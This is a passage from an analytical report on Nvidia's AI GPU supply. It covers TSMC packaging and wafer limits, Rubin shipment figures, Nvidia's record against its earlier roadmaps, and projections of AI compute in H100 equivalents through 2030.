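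*Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*, an undated investment summary, gives the only available figures for Nvidia's allotment, 650,000 "units" for 2026 and 840,000 for 2027. The units are almost certainly CoWoS wafers, since 650,000 GPUs would fill only about 9,000 racks.

On that reading, Nvidia's allotment averages 54,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 70,000 in 2027. If TSMC's capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures in the table, Nvidia's share falls from about 54% to between 36% and 42%. A decline would fit Morgan Stanley's forecast that AMD will use more CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia's share will shrink (reported in Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Nvidia would still get 29% more wafers than in 2026 because TSMC's total capacity is growing quickly.

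Nvidia can also use other packaging companies. In November it said it was expanding its packaging capacity with Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL). Wei said in July that he welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology, EMIB, because the packaging shortage "limits my customers' growth" and more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers.

### From wafers to packages

This example follows the GPUs for 1,000 Vera Rubin racks, about the number Nvidia now ships each month. The low case combines the least favorable assumptions, and the high case combines the most favorable. The CoWoS assembly yield comes from *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). The other inputs are assumptions based on chip size.

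| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Die size | 858 mm² | 800 mm² |
| Whole dies per N3 wafer | 60 | 65 |
| Usable dies | 60% | 80% |
| GPUs' worth of dies per N3 wafer | 18 | 26 |
| Interposer size | 3,500 mm² | 3,000 mm² |
| Packages per CoWoS wafer | 10 | 14 |
| Packages that survive assembly | 98% | 98% |
| N3 wafers for 72,000 GPUs | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| CoWoS wafers for 72,000 GPUs | 7,300 | 5,200 |

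The interposer needs room for two GPU dies totaling up to 1,716 square millimeters, eight HBM stacks of roughly 130 square millimeters each, some small dies and the gaps between them. Few interposers fit on a round wafer because large rectangles leave a lot of unused space around its edge.

At 1,000 racks a month, Rubin uses only 4% to 6% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and about 2% of its N3 wafers, so TSMC's total capacity cannot explain why Nvidia ships 1,000 racks and not 2,000. The start-up of HBM4 and rack production are more likely causes, along with Nvidia's decision to keep making Blackwell. TrendForce estimates that Blackwell accounts for more than 70% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 (I-Connect007, *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments*).

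TSMC's capacity limits matter more when Rubin replaces Blackwell. Nvidia needs between 1.3 and 2.6 CoWoS wafers for each N3 wafer of GPU dies. Using all 70,000 of its monthly CoWoS wafers for Rubin would take 27,000 to 54,000 N3 wafers a month, or 12% to 31% of the N3 output estimated above. If Nvidia gets fewer N3 wafers than that, their supply limits Rubin production, and if it gets more, packaging does.

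Nvidia's N3 allotment is not public, so we can't calculate which limit applies. In March, Patel and colleagues said N3 was limiting AI chip output across the industry. Wei made his statement about packaging four months later. Both could be right about different customers, since a company with plenty of wafers can still lack packaging. N3 seems more likely to be the limit in 2027, because CoWoS capacity may rise by 50% to 100% during the year, while only two of the four new N3 factories are due to start production.

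### Why larger packages use more capacity

A four-die Rubin Ultra would need an interposer of perhaps 6,000 to 7,000 square millimeters, twice Rubin's. Only four to six would fit on a wafer. Suppose that 12 two-die packages or five four-die packages fit, and that Nvidia has 2 million good dies:

| | GPUs | CoWoS wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Two dies per package | 1,000,000 | 83,000 |
| Four dies per package | 500,000 | 100,000 |

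The packaging work rises by 20% even though the number of GPUs halves, so forecasters can't judge the pressure on TSMC from the unit count alone.

Package size is also a problem. TSMC said in October that it was producing packages of five times the reticle limit, or about 4,300 square millimeters, and developing versions of nine and 14 times. A four-die Rubin Ultra would be about seven or eight times the limit, larger than anything TSMC was making. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese report in April that chip factories were planning for two dies. SemiAnalysis reported three months later that Nvidia had canceled the four-die version, and the earlier report makes that claim more credible. The Taiwanese report also said TSMC's wafer starts were unchanged, which is consistent with Nvidia putting the same number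 of dies into twice as many packages.

Panel-based packaging would reduce the waste at the edge. In TSMC's version, CoPoS, a rectangular panel replaces the round wafer. Five interposers measuring 81 by 81 millimeters cover 46% of a wafer. Nine would fit on a square panel 310 millimeters on each side and cover 61% of it. Larger panels could waste an even smaller share of their area.

Panels bend more easily than wafers when they heat up, and TSMC needs new machines to handle them. In April, according to Focus Taiwan, the company expected CoPoS to enter mass production within the next few years. In October it described CoPoS as a way to control future costs. If production starts in 2028, as Kuo expects, panels could help TSMC make Feynman chips, but probably not Rubin or Rubin Ultra.

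### Substrates, boards and racks

The finished interposer sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the chip's tiny contacts to the much larger ones on the main board. The substrate has alternating layers of copper and an insulating film called ABF. Larger packages need larger substrates, often with more layers, so demand for substrate area can also grow faster than the number of GPUs.

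On November 17, Nvidia (2026) announced agreements with two substrate makers, Kinsus in Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. Kinsus plans to increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the added capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028, so Feynman will probably get most of the benefit. Kinsus is only one supplier, so Nvidia's total output won't necessarily grow 3.5-fold.

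Assembly companies then put the GPUs on boards and build them into racks. TrendForce names Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron as the main ones. Assembly companies can usually add a line much faster than TSMC can add a factory, but a shortage of circuit boards, power supplies or cooling equipment can leave finished GPUs in storage.

### What Nvidia has agreed to buy

By November 2026, Nvidia had made $540 billion in commitments, including $390 billion for supply, according to Shilov. If Nvidia's gross margin is still about 73%, its products cost roughly $31 billion to make in the latest quarter. The supply commitments would then cover about three years of production at the current rate, or less if Nvidia keeps growing.

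Commitments of this size give suppliers a reason to build factories for Nvidia and make it harder for competitors to get the same capacity. They also leave Nvidia with a large bill if demand falls. But they can't be converted into a number of chips, because they cover many different parts at changing prices. The Japanese bank Nomura expects revenue from AI servers to rise 143% in 2027 and shipments to rise only 54% (杨, 2026, *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*). That implies 58% more revenue per server, so estimating chip output from spending would greatly overstate its growth.

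### Nomura's 1.63 million units

EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reported that in November Nomura cut its combined 2026 estimate for Rubin and Rubin Ultra by 19%. Nomura also changed its forecasts for NVL72 racks, which include Blackwell.

| | Earlier forecast | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and Rubin Ultra units, 2026 | 2.02 million | 1.63 million |
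| NVL72 racks, 2026 | 62,000 | 60,000 |
| NVL72 racks, 2027 | 66,000 | 75,000 |

The two-year rack total rises from 128,000 to 135,000, so Nomura expects deliveries to be mostly delayed rather than lost. It attributes the delays to weak HBM4 yields, limited packaging capacity at TSMC and the difficulty of cooling denser systems. The claim about yields conflicts with SK Hynix's statement that its HBM4 yield was above plan, although Nomura may have been referring to other suppliers.

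Neither EconoTimes nor 杨 specifies whether a unit is a package or a bare die. 杨 calls the units chips and describes the number as chip supply, but the Chinese word for chip can mean either. The 1.63 million units would fill about 22,600 racks if they are packages, or about 11,300 if they are dies.

Both numbers are much higher than Nvidia's actual Rubin shipments. At the $7.8 million per rack that TrendForce reports, the first quarter's $20 billion in sales equals about 2,600 racks, and Nvidia has since shipped a little over 1,000 a month. Nomura is probably counting chips when they leave packaging, months before customers receive them in racks. The investment summary that gave Nvidia's CoWoS allotment also forecasts 1.5 million Rubin GPUs for 2026 but only about 6,000 racks, which would hold 432,000 of them.

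The unit is more likely packages, because analysts often estimate chip supply from CoWoS output, which consists of packages, and Nvidia had gone back to counting packages by 2026. The 1.63 million figure could still be off by a factor of two, and it is not an estimate of how many GPUs will be running in data centers by the end of the year.

### A16 and the 2028 date for Feynman

If Feynman uses TSMC's A16 process, as reported, it would move Nvidia's main GPU off N3. A16 puts the power wiring on the back of the wafer, a design TSMC calls Super Power Rail. To build it, TSMC has to bond the front of the wafer to a second wafer for support, thin the back, and then add the wiring. These extra steps take time and machines, so a factory would probably produce fewer A16 wafers than ordinary 2-nanometer ones in the same space.

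When TSMC announced A16 in April 2024, it planned to start volume production in the second half of 2026. It did not mention A16 in its prepared remarks on the July and October 2026 earnings calls. On both calls it gave a date of 2028 for A14, the next full generation, and in July it also gave 2029 for A12, which adds back-side power to A14. The omission leaves the current schedule for A16 unclear, but it is not evidence of a delay.

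A12 would arrive too late for a 2028 chip, and A14 will only just be entering volume production that year. If Feynman has back-side power and comes from TSMC, it almost certainly uses A16. Nvidia could not easily switch to another process if A16 were late, because engineers design each die for a specific process.

Nvidia said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin was in production, and volume shipments began in the third quarter. If Feynman followed the same pattern and shipped in the second half of 2028, TSMC would need to be making Feynman dies by about the beginning of that year. A16 could be a year behind its original schedule and still be ready by then.

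Nvidia may find capacity harder to secure than the process itself. TSMC expects the yearly capacity of its 2-nanometer family, on which A16 is based, to more than double in 2027. Phone makers and other AI chip designers want the same wafers, and Chen's sources said in September that 2-nanometer capacity was already short. Nvidia will also need N3 for Rubin HPC and, according to Patel and colleagues, for the LP40.

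With Feynman, the main limit on output could shift from CoWoS packaging to A16 wafers and die stacking. Stacking saves room on the interposer but doesn't reduce the amount of silicon each chip needs, and TSMC would also need enough equipment to bond the dies.

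## How well has Nvidia kept its earlier promises?

Nvidia has released its main GPUs in the years its roadmaps gave, which is easier than meeting the more precise dates it gave investors. Blackwell missed those dates by three to six months in 2024, and its 72-GPU racks did not ship in large numbers until about May 2025. The H200, Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin all arrived on time. Nvidia has also replaced or dropped some products it had announced, and Vera Rubin has slower memory and NVLink than the company promised in January 2026.

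### What counts as on time

A data-center GPU has several release dates. Nvidia announces it, says it is in full production, ships the first production units, reports the first large revenue, and then ships it in high volume. These steps took more than a year for Blackwell. Nvidia also sends customers test samples before production shipments begin, but the samples add very little computing power.

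The first production shipment is the fairest test of whether Nvidia met a roadmap date. "Full production" comes too early to count, and high volume depends on how much suppliers can make. A product that ships on time can still disappoint buyers if Nvidia has lowered its specifications or if few of them can get one.

Judging Nvidia's record requires the original roadmaps, because Nvidia redraws the slide each year and leaves out products it has dropped. The old slides can also be hard to read. The Next Platform had to correct the calendar years on its copy of the October 2023 roadmap.

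| Product | Promised date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2024 (October 2023 roadmap) | Shipping by mid-2024 | On time |
| B100 | 2024 (October 2023) | Nvidia sold Blackwell mainly as the B200 and GB200 | Replaced |
| X100 | 2025 (October 2023) | Blackwell Ultra came out instead | No such chip |
| B200 and GB200 racks | Late 2024 (March 2024 launch) | First production shipments between November 2024 and January 2025; many racks from about May 2025 | In 2024, but 3 to 6 months behind guidance |
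| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 (June 2024) | First systems in July 2025 | On time |
| Vera Rubin | 2026 (June 2024), then second half of 2026 (March 2025) | First production shipments in August 2026 | On time, some specifications lower |
| Rubin CPX | End of 2026 (September 2025 launch) | Missing from the March 2026 roadmap | Apparently dropped |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 (June 2024), then second half of 2027 (March 2025) | Not yet due | Reported Kyber delay, which Nvidia disputes |

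The X100 is the hardest to judge. Nvidia delivered one new architecture across 2024 and 2025, though its October 2023 slide seemed to show two. But "X" may only have been a placeholder, and Nvidia had promised no specifications for the chip.

Nvidia announced the B100 alongside the B200 in March 2024 as a lower-power version that would fit into servers designed for the H100. Customers mostly received the faster B200 or complete GB200 systems instead, so they lost little.

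### The Blackwell delay

In May 2024, two months after launching Blackwell, Nvidia said in its quarterly results that the platform was in full production. Huang told analysts that production shipments would start in the May–July quarter and increase in the next, and that customers would have Blackwell data centers running between November and January.

In early August, The Information reported that Nvidia had warned Microsoft and another large cloud company of a delay of at least three months. Engineers had found a design flaw unusually late, when the chip was close to mass production.

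Nvidia confirmed part of this at the end of the month, when it told analysts that it had changed the Blackwell GPU's mask to improve yield. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern a lithography machine projects onto the wafer to make one layer of a chip. Nvidia said it had not needed to change what the chip did. The design worked, but too many finished chips were faulty. Reuters reported in October that Huang had admitted the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault, which contradicted press reports of a dispute with TSMC.

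Nvidia did not describe the flaw in detail, but SemiAnalysis traced it to the packaging. Blackwell was the first Nvidia GPU to join two full-size dies in one package, and it used a new version of CoWoS in which small silicon bridges carry signals between the dies. The dies, the bridges and the material around them expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can bend the package and break connections. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia had to redesign the top metal layers of the GPU die and the solder bumps that connect it to the package.

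Even a small change to a mask can delay a chip by months, because a wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory, and packaging and testing add several weeks. The length of the reported delay therefore fits a single correction followed by a new production run.

The number of months lost depends on which event is measured:

| | Plan in May 2024 | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
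| First production shipments | May–July 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 | About 6 months |
| Main increase in shipments | August–October 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 | About 3 months |

Once production restarted, Blackwell sales grew faster than Nvidia had forecast. In August 2024, the company expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025, and it reported $11 billion. In the next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of Nvidia's $34 billion in data-center computing revenue, or about $24 billion.

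The delay did not reduce Nvidia's total revenue, which rose from $30 billion in the quarter ending in July 2024 to $35 billion and then $39 billion over the next two quarters. Customers kept buying Hopper GPUs while they waited. A forecaster who looked only at revenue would have missed the delay and might have assumed customers were receiving newer, faster chips than they were.

### The racks took longer

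The GB200 NVL72 was a much larger change than a new GPU alone. Most of Nvidia's earlier AI systems were air-cooled servers with eight GPUs, but the new rack needed liquid cooling and thousands of copper cables.

In November 2024, The Information reported that the racks were overheating and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times. In January 2025, it reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut or postponed some orders because of overheating and faulty connections between chips. By late May, according to the Financial Times, manufacturers had solved the main problems, which also included leaks and software bugs. Customers who did not want to wait could buy B200 GPUs in ordinary eight-GPU servers.

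That same month, Nvidia said the NVL72 rack was in "full-scale production", and customers were installing it in large numbers. Nvidia had first said that the Blackwell platform was in full production a year earlier, when the chip still needed a new mask. The promised Blackwell data centers, at least those built from NVL72 racks, were therefore roughly four to six months late.

In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that the major cloud companies were "each" deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks a week on average, a widely repeated figure that cannot be right as worded. At that rate, two companies would have installed 26,000 racks in a quarter. Nvidia's total quarterly revenue was then $44.1 billion, so each rack could have cost at most $1.7 million, even if Nvidia had sold nothing else. Analysts usually put the price at about $3 million. The figure makes more sense as a total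 for all the large cloud companies, and in August 2025 Kress gave about 1,000 racks a week as the output of all Nvidia's suppliers.

### Blackwell Ultra reused the rack

The change to Blackwell Ultra was much quicker. CoreWeave received its first production GB300 system in early July 2025, about two months after Nvidia sent out the first samples. In the quarter from August to October, the GB300 made up about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, according to Nvidia.

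The GB300 went from sample shipments to most of the revenue in one quarter. The first Blackwell systems took three quarters. Nvidia shipped samples between May and July 2024, and Blackwell became the larger part of computing revenue in the quarter from February to April 2025. The GB300 reused its predecessor's rack, and suppliers had already solved that rack's early problems.

### Vera Rubin in 2026

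Nvidia's statements about Vera Rubin did not follow the usual order:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| January 5 | Rubin is "in full production"; products due in the second half of the year |
| March 16 | Seven chips are "in full production" |
| May 31 | The platform is "ramping into full production"; production shipments due "this fall" |
| August 26 | Production shipments began earlier in the month |
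| November 17 | The NVL72 rack "has shipped" |
| December 1 | Shipments exceed 1,000 racks a month |

The May wording seems weaker than the January claim by Nvidia (2026), probably because the two described different things. In January, Nvidia was launching a set of six chips. By May, it was announcing complete systems, and Nvidia (2026) said in the same press release that server makers were already in "full-scale production". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* dates the increase in component production to the spring. If so, "full production" in January probably meant only that the factories had begun making chips for sale.

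The first production shipments came in August, about seven months after the January statement and five after the March one. This was on schedule, because Nvidia had always said finished products would come in the second half of the year. August was also slightly earlier than the "fall" date Nvidia gave in May. It fits the schedule in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*, which projected that shipments would keep growing through the first half of 2027.

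The revenue forecast was accurate too, although Nvidia made it only two months before the quarter ended. In Nvidia's *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Kress expected Vera Rubin to provide about 20% of data-center revenue in the quarter ending in October. AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings* reports that it provided nearly $20 billion, which is 18–19% of the $107.6 billion total.

Buck gave the December figure in a talk in Washington, 陈 reported. 박 adds that the racks were going to both the largest cloud companies and newer AI cloud companies, and that the first deliveries came only a month after the first production rack.

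The monthly rate seems to have grown little since the first quarter of sales. If the $20 billion equals about 2,600 racks, Nvidia shipped them in less than three months, so it was already averaging at least 900 a month. It may have started fast partly because it had increased its inventory to $32 billion by July to prepare for the launch. But some of the revenue may have come from Vera CPUs and network equipment sold separately, in which case Nvidia shipped fewer racks in the first quarter and the rate has grown more since.

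### Was it the fastest start?

Nvidia calls Vera Rubin the fastest product ramp in its history. It said the same about the H200 in November 2024 and about Blackwell three months later. A company that doubles its revenue every year or so will often break its own sales records, even if each new product takes as long as the last one to reach customers.

Power is a better basis for comparison than dollars. Nvidia said in August 2026 that it could earn about $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell systems and $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin.

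| First quarter of large sales | Revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $11 billion | $25 billion | 0.44 gigawatts |
| Vera Rubin | $20 billion | $40 billion | 0.5 gigawatts |

By this measure, Vera Rubin's first quarter was only about 14% larger than Blackwell's, although its revenue was 82% higher. The true difference may be somewhat greater, because the $40 billion includes Groq LPX racks, which few if any customers had received by October.

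Blackwell production also had more time to increase. Suppliers were making about 1,000 Blackwell racks a week in August 2025, at most nine months after production shipments started. Vera Rubin will reach the nine-month point in May 2027. To match Blackwell by then, Nvidia would have to ship about 4,300 Vera Rubin racks a month, roughly four times the rate Buck gave in December.

### How long each step took

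The next table shows the number of months between events. Blackwell's figures are ranges because Nvidia gave only the quarter, not the month, of its first production shipments.

| Months to first production shipments | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first appearance on a roadmap | 13–15 | 13 | 26 |
| From product launch | 8–10 | 4 | 7 |
| From first claim of "full production" | 6–8 | Claim came after shipments | 7 |
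| Delay against Nvidia's guidance | About 6 | 0 | 0 |

Blackwell and Rubin have similar gaps between Nvidia's claim of full production and the first shipments, even though only Blackwell had a serious flaw. If Blackwell's production had gone to plan, its gap would have been two months at most. Nvidia made the claim much earlier in Rubin's development than in Blackwell's, so "full production" does not mark a fixed point in the schedule.

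Nvidia shipped the first racks on time, but Nomura's November cut to its 2026 estimate suggests that output fell short of what analysts expected. Nvidia does not publish a target for the number of GPUs, so nobody outside the company can say whether it missed its own plan.

### Specifications and canceled products

Rubin kept its date while Nvidia changed its memory bandwidth several times and lowered its NVLink speed.

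Nvidia's main speed claim for Rubin held up, but only when using the chip's sparse FP4 figure. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* reported in March 2025 that the Rubin rack would be 3.3 times as fast as a GB300 rack. The 2025 specifications suggested this limitation, because the FP8 figure was only a third of the FP4 figure, and halving the number of bits normally just doubles the speed.

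Nvidia's plans change more for products further from release. In June 2024, its slide showed Rubin Ultra with 12 stacks of HBM4. By March 2025, the plan was 16 stacks of HBM4E, and later reports suggest much less memory. The rack plan has also become less definite. In March 2025, Nvidia showed Rubin Ultra only in the Kyber rack, but a year later it listed the Oberon rack as well.

Rubin CPX stayed on Nvidia's roadmap for an even shorter time. Nvidia announced it in September 2025 and still listed it among its achievements that November, but had removed it from the roadmap by March 2026. A Tom's Hardware headline about Buck's press session at the March conference refers to "shelving CPX". A customer who had designed a service around the chip would have had to change plans within six months of the announcement.

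The roadmap can also omit products that Nvidia later adds. The Groq LPU was not on the March 2025 roadmap but became part of the 2026 platform. In August 2026, Nvidia told analysts to expect volume shipments of LPX racks by late October. It did not say in its headline results for that quarter whether it had met that date.

### What made Blackwell late

The four generations that have shipped since 2023 differ in how much Nvidia changed at once:

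| | New architecture | New memory generation | New packaging | New rack | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | No | Yes | No | No | On time |
| Blackwell | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 to 6 months late |
| Blackwell Ultra | No | No | No | No | On time |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes | No | No | On time |

A new architecture does not seem to cause a delay by itself, since Vera Rubin had one and arrived on time. New memory did not delay the H200 or Vera Rubin either, although it probably explains why Rubin's bandwidth fell short of Nvidia's target. Blackwell was the only generation with new packaging and a new rack. A packaging flaw delayed the GPU, and rack problems slowed deployment after Nvidia had fixed the GPU.

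This suggests that Nvidia's chips stay closer to schedule than its new racks, but the evidence is weak because the yearly schedule has produced only one new rack design for GPUs so far. The Quantum-X photonic switch fits the same pattern, since it also depended on a new kind of packaging and seems to have missed its early 2026 date.

Four generations are also too few to give a reliable success rate. Three were on time, and from that record someone who began with no opinion about Nvidia's reliability could only conclude that the true rate is probably between about 35% and 90%. The generations are not independent either, since Vera Rubin benefited from the repairs to Blackwell's rack.

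Based on this record, a two-die Rubin Ultra in an Oberon rack would resemble Blackwell Ultra, and its main risk would be the new memory. The four-die version in Kyber would need a larger package and a new rack at the same time, as Blackwell did. SemiAnalysis expects Kyber to slip by more than twelve months, which would be at least twice as long as Blackwell's delay.

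## What does the roadmap imply for AI compute through 2030?

If Nvidia keeps to its roadmap, by the end of 2030 it will have sold about 16 times as much AI computing power as it had by the end of 2026. That is roughly a doubling every year, which is slower than the growth between 2022 and 2025. The estimate depends much more on how many chips Nvidia's suppliers can make than on whether Feynman arrives on time. Forecasters can estimate chip output from shipments, revenue or electricity.

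### Counting in H100s

Forecasters add up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, the number of H100 GPUs that could do the same number of operations per second. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI, put total sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei at more than 15 million H100 equivalents.

The conversion depends on the number format. An H100 does about 1.98 petaflops in dense FP8 and half that in 16-bit formats. It has no FP4 mode, so the FP4 rows below compare Rubin's FP4 speed with the H100's FP8 speed.

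| Format used for Rubin | Rubin | H100 | H100s per Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 50 petaflops | 1.98 petaflops | 25 |
| FP4, dense | 35 petaflops | 1.98 petaflops | 18 |
| FP8, dense | 17.5 petaflops | 1.98 petaflops | 8.8 |
| 16-bit, dense | 4 petaflops | 0.99 petaflops | 4 |

FP4 figures overstate training compute. The headline figure is the sparse inference rate, and even the dense rate applies only to work that can be done in 4 bits. Training usually needs higher precision for at least some calculations. Press reports often omit the format. For example, *Nvidia Unveils AI Platform, DLSS 5, Predicts $1 Trillion Revenue* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the Vera Rubin rack "3.6 exaflops of compute", almost three times its 1.26 exaflops in FP8.

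The estimates below use dense FP8, so a Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100s and a Blackwell GPU, whether B200 or B300, as 2.5.

### Three ways to estimate new compute

Each method estimates the number of GPUs and then multiplies it by the speed of one GPU:

units: compute = racks shipped × GPUs per rack × operations per GPU

revenue: compute = revenue ÷ price per GPU × operations per GPU

power: compute = gigawatts added ÷ watts per GPU × operations per GPU

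The first method can start from Buck's figure of more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, which 박 converts to 72,000 GPUs. That is about 630,000 H100 equivalents a month. Blackwell added about 780,000 H100 equivalents a month at the August 2025 rate of 1,000 racks a week, given in a copy of the earnings call published by climateerinvest (2025). Vera Rubin shipments in December 2026 therefore added less computing power than Blackwell production had 16 months earlier.

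The second method is similar to Epoch AI's, which splits Nvidia's revenue by GPU model, mostly using comments from earnings calls, and then uses reported prices to estimate the number of units. For Vera Rubin, the inputs are $20 billion in its first quarter of sales and TrendForce's price of $7.8 million per rack.

Nvidia has published most of the numbers for the third method. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress put the company's revenue opportunity per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, so Vera Rubin's $20 billion in sales corresponds to half a gigawatt. She also said a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs of each generation, which works out to 2.83 kilowatts per GPU.

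| Vera Rubin, per quarter | Calculation | GPUs | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3,000 racks × 72 | 216,000 | 1.9 million |
| Revenue | $20 billion ÷ $7.8 million × 72 | 185,000 | 1.6 million |
| Power | 0.5 gigawatts ÷ 2.83 kilowatts | 176,000 | 1.6 million |

Blackwell still accounts for most of Nvidia's sales. Subtracting Vera Rubin from data-center revenue in the August–October quarter leaves about $88 billion, or 3.5 gigawatts at $25 billion per gigawatt. A GB300 uses about 2.1 kilowatts in the rack, or perhaps 2.3 with cooling, so 3.5 gigawatts is enough for 1.5 million GPUs, equivalent to 3.8 million H100s. Adding Vera Rubin brings the total to about 5.4 million H100 equivalents. Vera Rubin supplied about 30% of that computing power and less than a fifth of the revenue.

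The same inputs show how much cheaper computing power has become:

| | Revenue per gigawatt | GPUs per gigawatt | H100 equivalents per gigawatt | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace Blackwell | $25 billion | 435,000 | 1.1 million | $23,000 |
| Vera Rubin | $40 billion | 353,000 | 3.1 million | $13,000 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The first two estimates cover different periods. Buck was describing shipments around the start of December, while the $20 billion comes from August to October, when production shipments were just beginning.

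The revenue and power estimates are close partly because both start from the same $20 billion. At $40 billion per gigawatt and 2.83 kilowatts per GPU, Nvidia would receive about $8.2 million per rack, which is near TrendForce's price. This suggests that the price is consistent with Nvidia's power figures, but it doesn't confirm how many racks Nvidia sold. If the $20 billion includes separately sold CPUs or network equipment, both estimates are too high.

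Power per GPU is uncertain too. Nvidia's 100-megawatt example implies 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, while TrendForce's figure for the rack implies 3.1 before cooling. Half a gigawatt could therefore power 160,000 to 200,000 GPUs. Power is a more useful starting point when a company publishes its capacity but not its chip purchases. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts OpenAI's yearly power figures into compute using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time.

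Measured power can also lag behind sales. Kress expected the smaller AI cloud companies to grow from about 3 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 at the end of 2026, an increase of 5. They belong to a customer group that provides about 45% of data-center revenue, so all of Nvidia's customers together might add around 11 gigawatts that year. Nvidia's sales imply about 15. Some of the difference is probably equipment customers have bought but not switched on, and some is capacity installed by the group's other customers, which this estimate leaves out.

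Nomura's figure of 1.63 million Rubin units for 2026 is much further from the shipment figures, probably because it includes chips not yet in racks. If Nvidia sold 2,600 racks in the first quarter of sales and 1,000 a month after that, it will have shipped only about 330,000 Rubin GPUs in racks by the end of December. If Nomura's units are packages, about 1.3 million would not yet be in racks, enough for 18 months of shipments at 1,000 racks a month. A stockpile that large makes sense only if rack output is about to rise steeply, as it must for Nvidia to meet its 2027 guidance. If the units are dies, the stockpile would be fewer than 500,000 packages. In either case, a forecaster who counted all 1.63 million units as running GPUs would overstate Rubin's contribution at the end of 2026 about fivefold.

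### What Nvidia expects to sell

Nvidia has raised its demand figures quickly. Its earlier figure was about $500 billion in firm demand and purchase orders for Blackwell and Rubin through 2026, according to Kanchwala. In March 2026, Huang raised the outlook to at least $1 trillion for 2025 through 2027. In August, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, and in November it raised the forecast to about 75%.

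The $500 billion figure seems to have been too low. Nvidia reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports guidance of nearly $130 billion for the current quarter, which should bring fiscal 2027 revenue to about $420 billion. The two years would then total about $636 billion. Data centers provide roughly nine-tenths of that, or more than $570 billion, though a small part is from older Hopper products.

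Growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $735 billion and the three-year total to almost $1.4 trillion. Before the August call, analysts expected about $570 billion for fiscal 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

Nvidia calls its growth forecast "supply-constrained". Customers' forecasts implied growth of about 100%, and Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through the end of fiscal 2028. When asked to rank the constraints, Huang said the entire supply chain was "challenged". He also said Nvidia was publishing a full-year forecast so that suppliers, customers and investors would plan from the same numbers, which makes the forecast partly a request to suppliers to expand.

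Some of the demand depends on Nvidia's own money. Kress said that about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year would come from AI laboratories for which it expects to use its balance sheet. Nvidia had already invested nearly $50 billion in such laboratories and was helping to arrange more than $500 billion in outside financing. If lenders became more cautious, these customers would have trouble paying for their orders.

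Some of the growth will also come from price increases that take effect at the start of fiscal 2028. If they accounted for a tenth of that year's revenue, Nvidia would have sold 10% fewer chips than the same revenue would have bought at the old prices.

### Three cases for 2027 to 2030

The projection starts with about 31 million H100 equivalents sold by Nvidia by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that all chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and Nvidia's share of roughly 60% comes to 12 million. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue implies about 19 million more, including 15 million from Blackwell. The projection treats Nvidia's fiscal years as calendar years.

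All three cases use the same estimate for 2027. Nvidia's growth forecast implies about $685 billion in data-center revenue, which corresponds to 4 million Blackwell packages and 4 million Rubin packages at the revenue per gigawatt given above. Together they add 45 million H100 equivalents. This assumes a large increase in Vera Rubin output, to an average of about 4,600 racks a month if every GPU goes into an NVL72. If output increased more slowly and Nvidia earned the same revenue from 3 million Rubin and 6 million Blackwell packages, the total would fall only to 41 million.

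In the on-schedule case, the number of packages grows by 25% a year after 2027, close to the growth in NVL72 racks that Nomura expects in 2027. Rubin and Rubin Ultra make up all sales in 2028, and Feynman makes up half in 2029 and all in 2030. A four-die Rubin Ultra counts as two packages because its announced FP8 speed per die is the same as Rubin's. For Feynman, the projection uses Huang's 1.5-fold gain from extra transistors, which gives 13.2 H100 equivalents per package.

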